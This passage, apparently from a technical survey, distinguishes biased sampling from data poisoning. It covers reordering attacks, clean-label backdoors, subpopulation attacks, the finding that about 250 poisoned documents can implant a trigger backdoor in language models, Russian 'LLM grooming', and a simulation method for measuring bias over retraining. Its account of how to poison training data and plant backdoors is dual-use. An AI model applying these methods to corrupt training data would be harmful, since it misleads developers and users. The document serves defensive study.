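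The adversary watches the first pass through the data and trains a separate small model on the same batches. From then on, the adversary ranks the examples by how badly the small model handles them and feeds them to the main model in a harmful order, such as easiest to hardest. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, a normally trained model classified 90.5% of the test images correctly. Reordering individual images cut this to between 26% and 31%, depending on the order used.

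Even those figures overstate the attacked models' accuracy, because they come from the best point in training, at the end of the first pass, before the reordering began. Afterwards, the models did little better than guessing. Reordering whole batches without changing their contents was less harmful, leaving accuracy at 78% to 80%. On a collection of news articles, reordering whole batches had almost no effect, while rearranging individual articles cut accuracy from 91% to between 57% and 89%.

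A more elaborate attack combines ordering with selection. The adversary calculates how a batch of doctored images would change the model, then searches for a batch of genuine images that would change it in nearly the same way. Shumailov and colleagues used this to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in an image. When the adversary had full access to the model, the backdoor worked on up to 91% of test images on average, compared with over 99% when the researchers trained on doctored images. With a different pattern of nine white lines, it worked on at most 34% on average. Genuine samples can thus imitate the effect of fabricated ones, but only if the adversary controls which samples the model trains on at each step.

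Newer work suggests that the effect of ordering varies widely between settings. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), an adversary placed a short, carefully ordered run of genuine examples at the start of training. Accuracy fell, but the paper calls the effect modest, and the model kept learning. In the same study, fabricated samples caused losses that were still substantial after five passes through the data. Position also matters for language models, though the evidence is for harmful samples rather than genuine ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that harmful samples worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning, and that enough clean training afterwards nearly eliminated their effect.

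Pure reordering differs from collection bias because it leaves the frequency of every kind of example unchanged. The source shares, the total variation distance and the share of view A stay the same, so no audit of the data set's composition could reveal it. Some mathematical guarantees against poisoning do not cover it either. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), for instance, assumes that the order of the samples stays fixed.

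The two attacks also require different kinds of access. Reordering requires access to the developer's systems, such as the storage software or the code that draws the batches. A website or hospital that supplies data doesn't have this access. If the developer shuffles the data properly, any order a source imposed is lost. Shuffling doesn't correct for a source that supplies too much of one kind of document, because it preserves the proportions in the data.

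## How biased sampling differs from data poisoning

Biased sampling and data poisoning can leave a model with the same error. The clinic's database holds 600 records of older patients, of whom 120 are ill, so it shows the correct illness rate of 20%. If an attacker relabels 80 of the healthy patients as ill, the rate rises to 200 out of 600, or 33%. If nobody alters a record but half of the healthy patients never enter the database, the rate is 120 out of 360, which is also 33%. A model that predicts illness from age alone would learn a rate of 33% in both cases.

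If the clinic checked each database against the patients' files, it would find 80 wrong labels in the relabelled database and none in the incomplete one. Correcting those labels would restore the true rate. To restore it in the incomplete database, the clinic would have to add the missing patients or count each remaining healthy patient twice.

| Criterion | Biased sampling | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
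| Is each sample genuine? | Yes | Usually not, because attackers alter or invent samples |
| Are the labels true? | Yes | Often not, but some attacks keep them true |
| Does it require intent? | No | Yes |
| How does the effect depend on amount? | It grows with the source's share of the relevant samples | It varies by attack, and a few hundred documents can be enough at any scale |
| What can an inspector of single samples see? | Nothing wrong | False labels or odd content, but sometimes nothing |
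| What repairs the damage? | Restoring the right proportions | Finding and removing or correcting the bad samples |

### Where the official definition draws the line

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning called *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The current edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025) defines data poisoning as an adversary adding samples to the training data or changing existing ones.

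This definition requires an adversary. The taxonomy leaves out failures that arise without one, so a crawler that misses every page behind a paywall does not count as poisoning, however badly it skews the data. But the definition does not require the inserted samples to be false, so it covers p-tampering and the attack by Chang and colleagues, both of which use only genuine samples.

Withholding samples is harder to classify. A hospital that deliberately leaves out healthy patients doesn't insert or modify any data, but it might still fit the looser wording in the taxonomy's glossary, under which the adversary "controls part of the training data".

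Adversarial sampling is thus a form of sampling bias that also counts as poisoning, at least when the adversary adds samples. It behaves like any other sampling bias during inspection and repair. The database with the missing healthy patients looks the same whether a busy nurse skipped them or an attacker hid them, and the same weights correct it. Intent matters more after the correction, because a nurse's habits probably won't change in response, but an attacker can study the correction and choose different records.

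### Attacks that fall between the two

The first two criteria, genuine samples and true labels, often come apart:

| Case | Features | Labels | Intent | What checking single samples can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Genuine | False | Yes | The false labels, if the inspector knows the truth |
| Clean-label attack with altered features | Altered | True | Yes | Often nothing a person would notice |
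| Subpopulation attack | Genuine in its basic form | False in its basic form | Yes | The false labels, if the inspector knows the truth |
| Adversarial sampling | Genuine | True | Yes | Nothing |
| Unintended sampling bias | Genuine | True | No | Nothing |

The attacker used **label flipping** on the clinic's 80 healthy patients, which requires no technical knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may need to flip a large percentage of the labels to ruin a model's overall accuracy, and the developer would then probably notice the drop. Changing the model's answer on a few chosen cases requires flipping far fewer labels.

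**Clean-label attacks** alter the features of training examples but leave the labels correct, often because the attacker has no control over them. For example, attackers can submit files to a service that collects malware, but antivirus software labels each file.

One such method, which *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes in detail, makes a classifier mistake one particular image for something else. Suppose the attacker wants it to label a certain photograph of a dog, x_t, as a cat. The attacker starts from an ordinary photograph of a cat, x_b, and searches for an image x that minimises

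‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖².

Here f turns an image into the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The first term pulls the new image's representation towards the dog's, while the second keeps the new image's pixels close to those of the original cat. β sets the balance between them. The result still looks like a cat, and "cat" is the right label. A model that trains on several such images learns to label the region around x_t "cat", and so misclassifies the dog.

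These attacks suit cases in which a developer adapts a public model, because the attacker can then calculate f. They often fail when the attacker doesn't know the model's design or training settings. Unlike images chosen by adversarial sampling, the altered images are not in-distribution samples. Nobody would have photographed them, even though a person would accept both the picture and the label.

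It can be hard to say whether data is genuine. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* also describes an attack on a spam filter in which the attacker sends spam full of words from legitimate email. Users correctly mark the messages as spam, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking legitimate email. The messages are real spam, but the attacker wrote them to train the filter.

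**Subpopulation attacks** damage a model's performance on one group but not on others. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who cannot see the training data or change existing samples, but has a separate data set from the same distribution. In the basic version, the attacker picks a group of similar examples in that data set, gives them a false label and adds them to the training data. In CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs, adding 126 examples raised the error rate on one group to 74%, while accuracy elsewhere stayed about the same. In a collection of face photographs, adding 29 examples raised the error rate on one group by 50%.

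Here the labels are false, but the attacker gains influence in the same way as in biased sampling. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the number of samples the attacker needs is proportional to the size of the group, so the attacker's influence depends on their share of the group's samples, not of the whole data set. Source S and the adversary described by Chang and colleagues also gained their influence this way.

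Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some models cannot resist these attacks. One such model classifies each case by copying the labels of its nearest neighbours in the training data, so whoever supplies most of the samples in a small region decides the answers there. Existing defences also had limited success. Some remove the samples that a model fits worst, but genuine members of an unusual group may also fit badly, so a strict filter meant to remove poison could add sampling bias.

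### Counts and shares

Biased sampling and poisoning can require very different amounts of data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Alexandra Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports an October 2025 experiment in which the attacker's share of the data had little effect on whether the attack succeeded.

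The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the standard setting, each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw about 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

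The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The extra clean text did not visibly protect the larger models.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

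The formula for a source's share of a topic may explain why clean data did not dilute the poison. If no clean document contains the trigger, the attacker supplies all of the text about what follows it, however many clean documents are added. The attack then depends only on whether the model sees enough examples to learn the pattern. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data.

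A contested subject is different because other documents compete with the attacker's. Suppose someone adds 250 documents that all take view A on topic T:

| Other documents on the subject | Taking view A before | Taking view A after |
|---|---|---|
| None | No documents | 100% |
| 4,900 | 50% | 52.4% |
| 490,000 | 50% | 50.03% |

To raise view A's share from 50% to 63%, the attacker would need to add about 1,720 documents to a corpus of 4,900, or about 172,000 to a corpus of 490,000. The amount of text needed to shift an average grows in proportion to the rest of the corpus.

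The experiment therefore does not show that 250 documents can change a model's opinion of a politician, or its answer to a factual question that thousands of other documents address. As intended, the poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger. Anthropic describes the attacks as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training would persist through the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, or whether more complex behaviour would require more documents.

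If nobody else writes about a subject, one source can supply all the text on it, so the subject may be more like the trigger than like topic T. The experiment didn't test whether a few hundred documents would be enough to teach a model a false claim about an obscure village.

Biased sampling and data poisoning also need different repairs, because the effect of biased sampling depends on a source's share of the data, while poisoning depends more on the number of poisoned documents. Giving source S's documents a tenth of their weight removed most of the shift on topic T, but cutting 5,000 poisoned documents to 500 might barely help, since 500 are more than enough to implant a trigger. The developer has to find nearly all of them or train on clean data long enough to weaken the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training the model that switched to German, the backdoor weakened slowly,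 at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

The poisoned documents in that experiment end in gibberish, so a reader would notice them. Many other attacks use samples that look normal. A developer might hope to catch these attacks by testing the finished model for small input patterns that reliably change its answers.

But ordinary data sets also produce such patterns. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs that nobody had poisoned, for visual patterns strongly linked to particular labels. They used statistical tests to discard chance correlations, then showed that the remaining patterns changed models' predictions in predictable ways. The patterns worked on models with different designs, which suggests that they come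 from the data and not from a quirk of one model.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), researchers used 100 images to construct triggers that worked on three normally trained models and also on other models trained on the same data set. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives an example from ImageNet, where a small change to an image can make a model classify it as a tennis ball. The paper argues that without strong assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature.

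A backdoor in a model is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and may even come from biased sampling. If most of the tennis balls in a collection were photographed on courts of one colour, that colour would predict the label "tennis ball" in the collection but not in the world. The remedy would be to add photographs of tennis balls in other settings, because there would be no bad images to delete.

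### Testing the criteria on the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda, including false claims, in dozens of languages. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that the network publishes more than three million articles a year. The organisation, which studies disinformation, found the sites so awkward for human readers that it suspected they were meant for another audience. It coined the term *LLM grooming* for mass-producing and duplicating false stories online to influence language models.

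On most of the six criteria, the network fits poisoning better than biased sampling. Its articles are real web pages, but like the spam full of legitimate words, people would not have written them without a wish to influence the system. Web text has no labels, and the nearest equivalent is whether its claims are true. Many of the network's claims are false, so a fact-checker can find errors in individual articles. The evidence of intent is circumstantial because it rests on how the sites look and how much they publish.

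The effect of the network's volume of output is closer to biased sampling. If everything it published in a year entered a single Common Crawl archive of 2.14 billion pages, it would make up about 0.14% of the archive. The network could hardly change the overall mix of views on a subject that many other sources cover, but it could supply every page about an event it invented.

To repair a training set, a developer can remove all pages from known addresses, but an address list would miss copies on other websites, as it did with Chinese state texts. Hershkovitz (2026) notes in *Data Poisoning Primer* that material from the network has reached several language editions of Wikipedia, from which it could enter a training set under a reputable address.

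All of this concerns what the network could do to training data. The published tests mostly measure something else.

### Training data and live search

An assistant with access to a search engine can repeat a false claim without any change to its training. It turns the user's question into a search, fetches some pages, and writes an answer from them and from what the model learned in training. A page can affect answers as soon as the search engine indexes it, but only until the engine drops it. Text in training data takes longer to have an effect, because a developer must first collect it and train a model on it, but the effect then lasts as long as the model is in use.

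Vassilev and colleagues reserve "data poisoning" for training and use "resource control" for an attacker's control over outside material that a model reads while answering. Hershkovitz's broader definition of data poisoning includes tampering with collections that a model searches. A Pravda article that a model finds in a search while answering could therefore count as data poisoning for Hershkovitz but not for Vassilev and colleagues.

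The largest study of Russian sources in AI answers measured citations by assistants that search the web. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. The answers came from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews. The researchers counted how often they cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced:

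| Language of the question | Answers citing such a source |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

According to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*, the Pravda network accounted for only 44 of the 4,531 citations of hostile sources, or about 1%. The assistants cited the Russian foreign ministry, the state news agency Sputnik and long-established Russian-language sites far more often. Results ranged from 16.8% of Russian-language answers for OpenAI Search to 57.5% for Gemini, which suggests that the companies' search methods matter a great deal.

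Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the answers generally factual, so a citation to a hostile source does not prove that an answer is false. However, the assistants rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. They also cited hostile sources more often when the question was loaded. When it referred to discrimination against Russian speakers in Latvia, 80% of answers cited at least one hostile source, compared with 56.7% for a neutral question about minority-language rights.

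The centre's interpretation seems to have changed during the year. In September, its director, Jānis Sārts, said deliberate poisoning of language models was the most likely explanation, as bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на кремлевские источники* (2026) reported. He was describing an early test with more than 50 questions. He said a similar test in another country had not produced the same results, which seemed to point to a campaign aimed at Latvia.

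The November study weakened that argument. When researchers also asked about the 2026 Swedish election, 20.9% of the Russian-language answers cited hostile sources, compared with at most 0.6% in Swedish, English, Arabic and Somali. Citations of hostile sources in Latvia also did not increase as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore attribute the language gap mainly to how the assistants find and select sources. The lack of an increase is evidence against a campaign timed for the election, but not against one that had been running for years.

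In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which tracks online disinformation, published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*. The report tests the assistants where they are weakest, on *data voids*, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search, about such subjects. Each gave 128 answers on contested or false claims from sites that support the Kremlin. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

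An answer that repeats a claim may also warn the reader about it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude's flagged or contradicted it in 60% of cases and presented it as true in 28%, while Mistral's flagged or contradicted it in 20% and presented it as true in 48%. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral at one point simply answered yes, but when GDI asked it the question eight times, its answers ranged from accepting the claim to finding no evidence for it.

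The 70% figure applies only to subjects that GDI had selected as data voids, and ordinary questions should give much lower rates. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots in April 2025 with 13 prompts, some on widely debunked claims and some on obscure ones. Of 416 answers, 5% supported disinformation and 8% cited the Pravda network. Almost all the Pravda citations came in response to prompts about details that mainstream media had not covered.

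Alyukov and colleagues take this as evidence for data voids and against grooming. They also criticise a widely cited finding by the company NewsGuard that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. In their view, NewsGuard used obscure prompts, did not publish the full set, and counted answers that had identified a claim as disinformation. These objections are reasonable, but both explanations can be true, because a network that invents an event creates a data void and fills it at the same time.

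The Latvian study and GDI's test both recorded what assistants wrote with search available, so neither shows that Russian text has shifted a model's training data. A model with perfectly balanced training data could still cite Sputnik if the search engine ranked Sputnik first. The reports about Volnoye dated from July 2026, and the models repeated them within weeks or months, so the models almost certainly found them by searching. The same limit applies to the American Sunlight Project's estimate that chatbot users in the European Union see at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. That estimate relies on a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which found that chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of answers.

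The results do not rule out an effect of training either. A model's training may influence which search results it relies on, or how readily it accepts a claim in the question. GDI came closest to separating the effects of training and search when it blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed between the two conditions, at 10 and 13. Other websites may have carried the same claims, the questions may have suggested the answer, or the model may have drawn on its training, and 34 answers are too few to distinguish these explanations.

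A direct test would be to turn search off and ask the same questions of versions of a model trained with and without the network's pages. Waight and colleagues did something similar by training an open model on Chinese state news.

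## Simulating a biased source over repeated retraining

Training a model with and without one source measures that source's effect at a single point in time. But developers retrain models as new data comes in, and a source can grow, shrink or disappear between rounds of training. A simulation can show how far a model drifts while a biased source is active and how long the model takes to recover once the source stops. The tester also knows the exact size of the simulated bias, which nobody knows for open text.

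### The procedure

1. Choose a data set to stand for the target distribution. Draw a starting training set and a separate reference set from it at random. Never train on the reference set or change it.
2. Build a biased sampler, which draws genuine samples from the rest of the data at skewed rates and leaves their features and labels alone.
3. Choose a schedule, meaning how many samples the biased source supplies in each round.
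4. Train the first model and measure it on the reference set. This is round 0.
5. In each later round, add ordinary samples and samples from the biased source, retrain the model and measure it again.
6. Stop the source, then keep retraining and measuring.
7. Repeat the whole test with other random seeds, and with other kinds of added data for comparison.

Taori and Hashimoto use a similar loop, with the latest model's outputs in place of samples from a biased source.

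*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) provides a template for a single round. The software treats the starting data as unbiased, injects a chosen bias into the training part only, and repeats this at several levels of bias. One demonstration under-sampled one group and then applied a method meant to make models fairer. On the biased data, the method seemed to improve the model more as the bias grew, but it made little difference on the untouched data.

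A validation set with the same skew as the training data can hide the damage completely. Zhang, Ren and colleagues showed this in *Stable but Wrong* (2026), using real chest X-rays with their original labels. They selected training images so that every enlarged heart came from a front-to-back X-ray and every healthy one from a back-to-front X-ray. The model was right on 97.9% of validation images with the same pairing, but on only 39.6% of 53 test images with the opposite pairing, which is worse than guessing. The bias was extreme, and the training set had only 275 images.

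The sampler needs only selection probabilities. To imitate a source whose documents take view A 95% of the time, using an evenly split pool, it keeps every document that takes view A and one in 19 of the others. To supply 400 documents, it goes through about 760, keeping 380 that take view A and 20 that don't. It should never draw the same document twice, because duplicates have their own effects, so the pool must be large. Five such rounds use up 1,900 documents that take view A. The adversary in Chang and colleagues' experiment similarly ran out of useful records.

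Useful schedules include a sudden start by the source at a fixed amount, a slow rise and a short burst. In a fourth, the source stays the same while other sources withdraw, as many publishers did. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues list the usual names for such patterns: sudden, gradual, recurring and incremental drift.

The tester also has to decide whether each round keeps or replaces the old data, and whether each model starts from scratch or from the previous model's parameters. Both choices should match what the developer does.

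### Comparison arms

A change in the biased model could come from the bias, from the extra data or from chance. Separating these requires several versions of the test, called arms. With 1,000 ordinary samples and 400 extra samples per round, they look like this:

| Arm | Added in each round | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | 1,000 ordinary samples | Shows how much the model changes anyway |
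| Unbiased | 1,000 ordinary samples and 400 random ones from the target distribution | Shows the effect of having more data |
| Biased | 1,000 ordinary samples and 400 from the biased source | Adds the effect of the skew |
| Poisoned | 1,000 ordinary samples and 400 that are known to do harm | Checks that the measurements can detect harm |

The biased and unbiased arms receive the same number of samples, so the difference between them is the effect of the bias. Comparing the biased arm with an arm that receives no extra data would mix that effect with the benefit of a larger training set.

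The poisoned arm tests whether the measurements can detect damage. If they stay flat even there, a flat result in the biased arm doesn't show that the bias is harmless. Zhang and colleagues describe a suitable poison for a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems and multiplied the final answers by 1.25 in problems about percentages, ratios and fractions. Accuracy on such problems fell from 67% to 11% within 1,000 training steps and later to about 6%. On other problems it fell only from 77% to about 70%. Meanwhile the training loss, the model's error on its own training data, dropped from 0.237 to 0.007, so a tester who watched only the loss would have thought that training was going well.

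Some poisoned data has little effect on a model. When Zhang and colleagues randomly changed half of the "automobile" labels in a set of small photographs, the model still recognised 92% to 94% of automobiles at the end. A poisoned arm built this way would make good measurements seem faulty, because there would be little damage for them to detect. The tester should therefore first confirm that the poison works on the chosen model.

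### What to measure

Let f_t be the model after round t, and let x₁ to x_n be the cases in the reference set. The bias statistic is the average of some number φ computed from each answer, such as 1 if the answer favours view A and 0 if it doesn't:

B_t = (1/n) Σ φ(x_i, f_t(x_i)), with change since round 0: ΔB_t = B_t − B_0.

Taori and Hashimoto compare the model with the original human-labelled data instead of with the first model, so their comparison also captures any bias the first model already had.

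Two numbers can summarise a whole run. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, define them for any measure of unfairness F, taken at k points in time:

average increase = (1/k) Σ F_i − F_1

maximum increase = max F_i − F_1.

The average is better for describing a lasting trend, and the maximum for ruling out a severe lapse at any point.

Error by subgroup is the share of wrong answers among the n_g reference cases in group g:

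E_t(g) = (1/n_g) Σ 1[f_t(x_i) ≠ y_i], summed over the cases in g.

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This measurement is necessary because overall accuracy can stay exactly the same while a subgroup gets much worse. Suppose 500 of 10,000 reference cases belong to a small group:

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Small group (500 cases) | 400 (80%) | 350 (70%) |
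| Everyone else (9,500 cases) | 8,550 (90%) | 8,600 (90.5%) |
| Overall (10,000 cases) | 8,950 (89.5%) | 8,950 (89.5%) |

The small group has 50 more errors and everyone else has 50 fewer. Even without the improvement elsewhere, overall accuracy would have fallen by only half a point. Differences between groups can be large in practice. In *WILDS*, a collection of data sets for studying such shifts (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a model that identifies land use from satellite images was right for 55.3% of the images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

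The reference set needs enough cases from every group. With 500 cases and 80% accuracy, the typical random error is about 1.8 points, so a ten-point drop would be easy to distinguish from random error but a two-point drop would not. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy for the class of interest was measured on only 50 images, so each image changed the result by two points.

The share of predictions that change between rounds is called *churn*:

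C_t = (1/n) Σ 1[f_t(x_i) ≠ f_{t−1}(x_i)].

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) points out that accuracy is a poor guide to churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that is 90% accurate and a newer one that is 91% accurate. They differ on 1% of cases if the newer model only corrects old mistakes, and on 19% if they are never both wrong on the same case.

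Churn is never zero in practice, even without bias. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured it on nine chemistry data sets. On each, they trained a small neural network on ten random resamples of the same training data and compared all 45 pairs of models. Average differences in accuracy ranged from 1.3 to 4.2 points across the data sets, but the paired models disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test molecules. A churn of 15% in the biased arm could therefore occur without the bias. The unbiased arm is the right baseline as long as it treats old data the same way, because successive models that share most of their training data should disagree less than models trained on fresh data each round.

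Averaging the predictions of five models, each trained on its own resample, reduced churn by 40% to 54% in the same study. This makes small effects easier to detect but requires five times as much training.

Suppose the source supplies its last samples in round T, and let U_t be the bias statistic in the unbiased arm. The number of rounds to recovery is the smallest r for which

|B_{T+r} − U_{T+r}| ≤ ε

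in that round and every later round of the test. The tester should set the tolerance ε beforehand, based on how much runs of the unbiased arm differ from one another. If a model has not recovered after ten rounds, the result is "more than ten".

Retraining can help a model recover on one measure but not on another. Motta and colleagues simulated 2,000 loan applicants whose ages were at first unrelated to their incomes or to loan approval. After they changed both relationships and retrained the model for accuracy alone, its weight on age went from almost zero to −3.45, and it became less fair. Retraining for fairness alone made it less accurate.

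### Why several seeds are needed

A random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of a training run, such as the network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Changing only the seed can change the result greatly. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the current model's predictions determined which false labels the automobile images received. Over five seeds, accuracy on automobiles averaged 50% after ten passes through the data, with a standard deviation of 33 points. After 20, 30 and 50 passes, the averages were 24%, 40% and 23%. With only one run at each length, a researcher could have concluded that longer exposure does more harm, less harm or no harm.

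Overall accuracy does not reveal how much individual predictions vary between retraining runs. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each of their models 100 times on 500 simulated patients. When they changed only the seed, a two-layer neural network's accuracy stayed at about 73.3%. Yet for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of each patient's predictions spanned an average of 14 percentage points. With new training patients each time, the span was 49 points, more than three times as wide, although Miller and Blume call the two effects comparable. Each seed in a simulation should therefore also control which samples the sampler draws.

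Averages over many cases can vary far less between seeds. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports how fine-tuning on two data sets changed a measure of bias inside a language model. The average changes were 0.291 and −0.051, with a standard deviation of 0.003 over three seeds. Three seeds are enough for a measurement like that, but the automobile experiment needs more.

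A few pilot runs can show how many are needed. She and colleagues keep adding runs until

1.96 × s / (m × √N) < 0.05,

where m is the average result, s is the standard deviation between runs and N is the number of runs. The average is then probably within 5% of its true value. If s is a tenth of m, the rule requires 16 runs, and if s is half of m, it requires 385. It fails when the true effect is close to zero, as it should be in the unbiased arm, because 5% of almost nothing is an impossible target. A fixed margin works better there. If runs differ by a standard deviation of two points, 16 runs are enough to estimate the average to within about one point.

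Using the same seeds in every arm also gives each biased run an unbiased counterpart with the same starting parameters and ordinary samples, so subtracting one run's result from the other's cancels some of the random variation.

### An example by hand

Suppose a training set starts with 4,900 documents on topic T, half of which take view A. Each round adds 1,000 balanced documents. In rounds 1 to 5, a biased source adds another 400, of which 380 take view A. Each of these rounds therefore brings in 1,400 documents, 880 of them taking view A. If the developer keeps all the old data, view A's share after five rounds is

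(2,450 + 5 × 880) / (4,900 + 5 × 1,400) = 6,850 / 11,900 = 57.6%.

If each round replaces the last, the share is 880 / 1,400 = 62.9%. After round 5, the source stops and only the balanced documents keep arriving.

| Round | Documents, old data kept | Taking view A | Share, old data kept | Share, old data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,900 | 2,450 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 6,300 | 3,330 | 52.9% | 62.9% |
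| 3 | 9,100 | 5,090 | 55.9% | 62.9% |
| 5 | 11,900 | 6,850 | 57.6% | 62.9% |
| 6 | 12,900 | 7,350 | 57.0% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 14,900 | 8,350 | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 16,900 | 9,350 | 55.3% | 50.0% |

If new data replaces the old data each round, recovery takes one round. If the old data stays, the source leaves 900 more documents for view A than an even split would contain, and later rounds can only dilute them. The remaining shift, which is 900 divided by the total number of documents, takes 12 rounds to halve and 79 to fall below one percentage point.

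*FairSense* reports similar average increases for the two policies but different maximum increases. Over rounds 0 to 10, the average increase is 5.3 points if the data accumulates and 5.8 points if it doesn't. The maximum increase is 7.6 points with accumulation and 12.9 without it.

The schedule's effect depends on the same choice. In the first three rows below, the source supplies 2,000 documents in total. In the last row, it also supplies 400 per round, but the other sources supply 500 instead of 1,000.

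| Schedule | Documents from the source, rounds 1 to 5 | Round 5, old data kept | Round 5, old data replaced | Peak, old data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 400 each round | 57.6% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Slow rise | 200, 300, 400, 500, 600 | 57.6% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Burst | 2,000 in round 3 | 57.6% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Others withdraw | 400 each round | 59.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

If the developer keeps the data from every round, the timing of the 2,000 documents no longer matters by round 5. If each round's data replaces the last, only the latest documents count, so a burst does the most damage, but its effect disappears when the next round replaces it. A tester who measured only the final model would miss an earlier burst.

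These figures describe the data, and a model's answers may not follow them. A model that always gives the more common view would favour A every time from round 1 through round 10, so its bias statistic would jump to 100% and show no recovery. It is therefore better to record the probability the model assigns to each view, or to sample many answers to each question.

Recovery can also depend on what data replaces the biased source. Zhang and colleagues simulated an automated search for the best point in a space of possible experiments, and examined 19 runs in which the model had settled on the wrong region. Adding ten correct observations from random places to the existing 332 did not change the model's choice of region in any run, but adding five from the neglected region changed it in all 19. A test can include a second recovery phase with targeted data to see whether the model recovers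 faster than it does with ordinary data.

### Expanding training windows

In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as a training set grows to include data that fits the present less and less well. They simulated 50 time periods, each with 5,000 people and 19 features per person. They trained a logistic regression on a window that extended further and further into the past, and tested it on the most recent period.

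They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. When nothing changed over time, more data helped slightly at first and then made no difference. When only the features shifted, performance stayed stable. When the relationship between features and outcomes shifted, which they call concept shift, performance was stable at first and then declined steadily as the window grew.

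In another simulation, concept shift affected only one of two groups. The model got worse for that group and better for the other, because the older data pulled it towards the unaffected group's pattern. The gap between the two groups' AUCs widened as the training set grew. When only the features of one group shifted, the gap stayed flat.

Sampling bias in the features may have been harmless partly because of the experiment's design. The researchers generated the outcomes with a logistic formula and trained a model of the same form, so the model could learn the right relationship from almost any mix of features. The bias could do more harm to a model that fits the true relationship less well.

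Yao and colleagues then used records of 1,307,789 students at 23 American community colleges to predict whether first-year students would return the following autumn. The test year was always 2021, and the training window reached back as far as 2010. Adding older years made little difference at some colleges, helped at others, and at still others helped at first and then did harm. Colleges where concept shift differed more between groups also tended to have larger AUC gaps, while differences in feature shift had no clear effect. Across all the data, neither kind of shift was clearly related to overall performance. Concept shift had a clear negative effect only among the largest training sets.

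The older data differed because the colleges and students had changed, not because a source was biased. But a source that selects by outcome within one subgroup, like the clinic that left out healthy older patients, creates concept shift in that subgroup. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that such a source is more dangerous than one that selects by features alone, and that it can make a model worse for one group while making it better for another.

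### Simulators of long-term fairness

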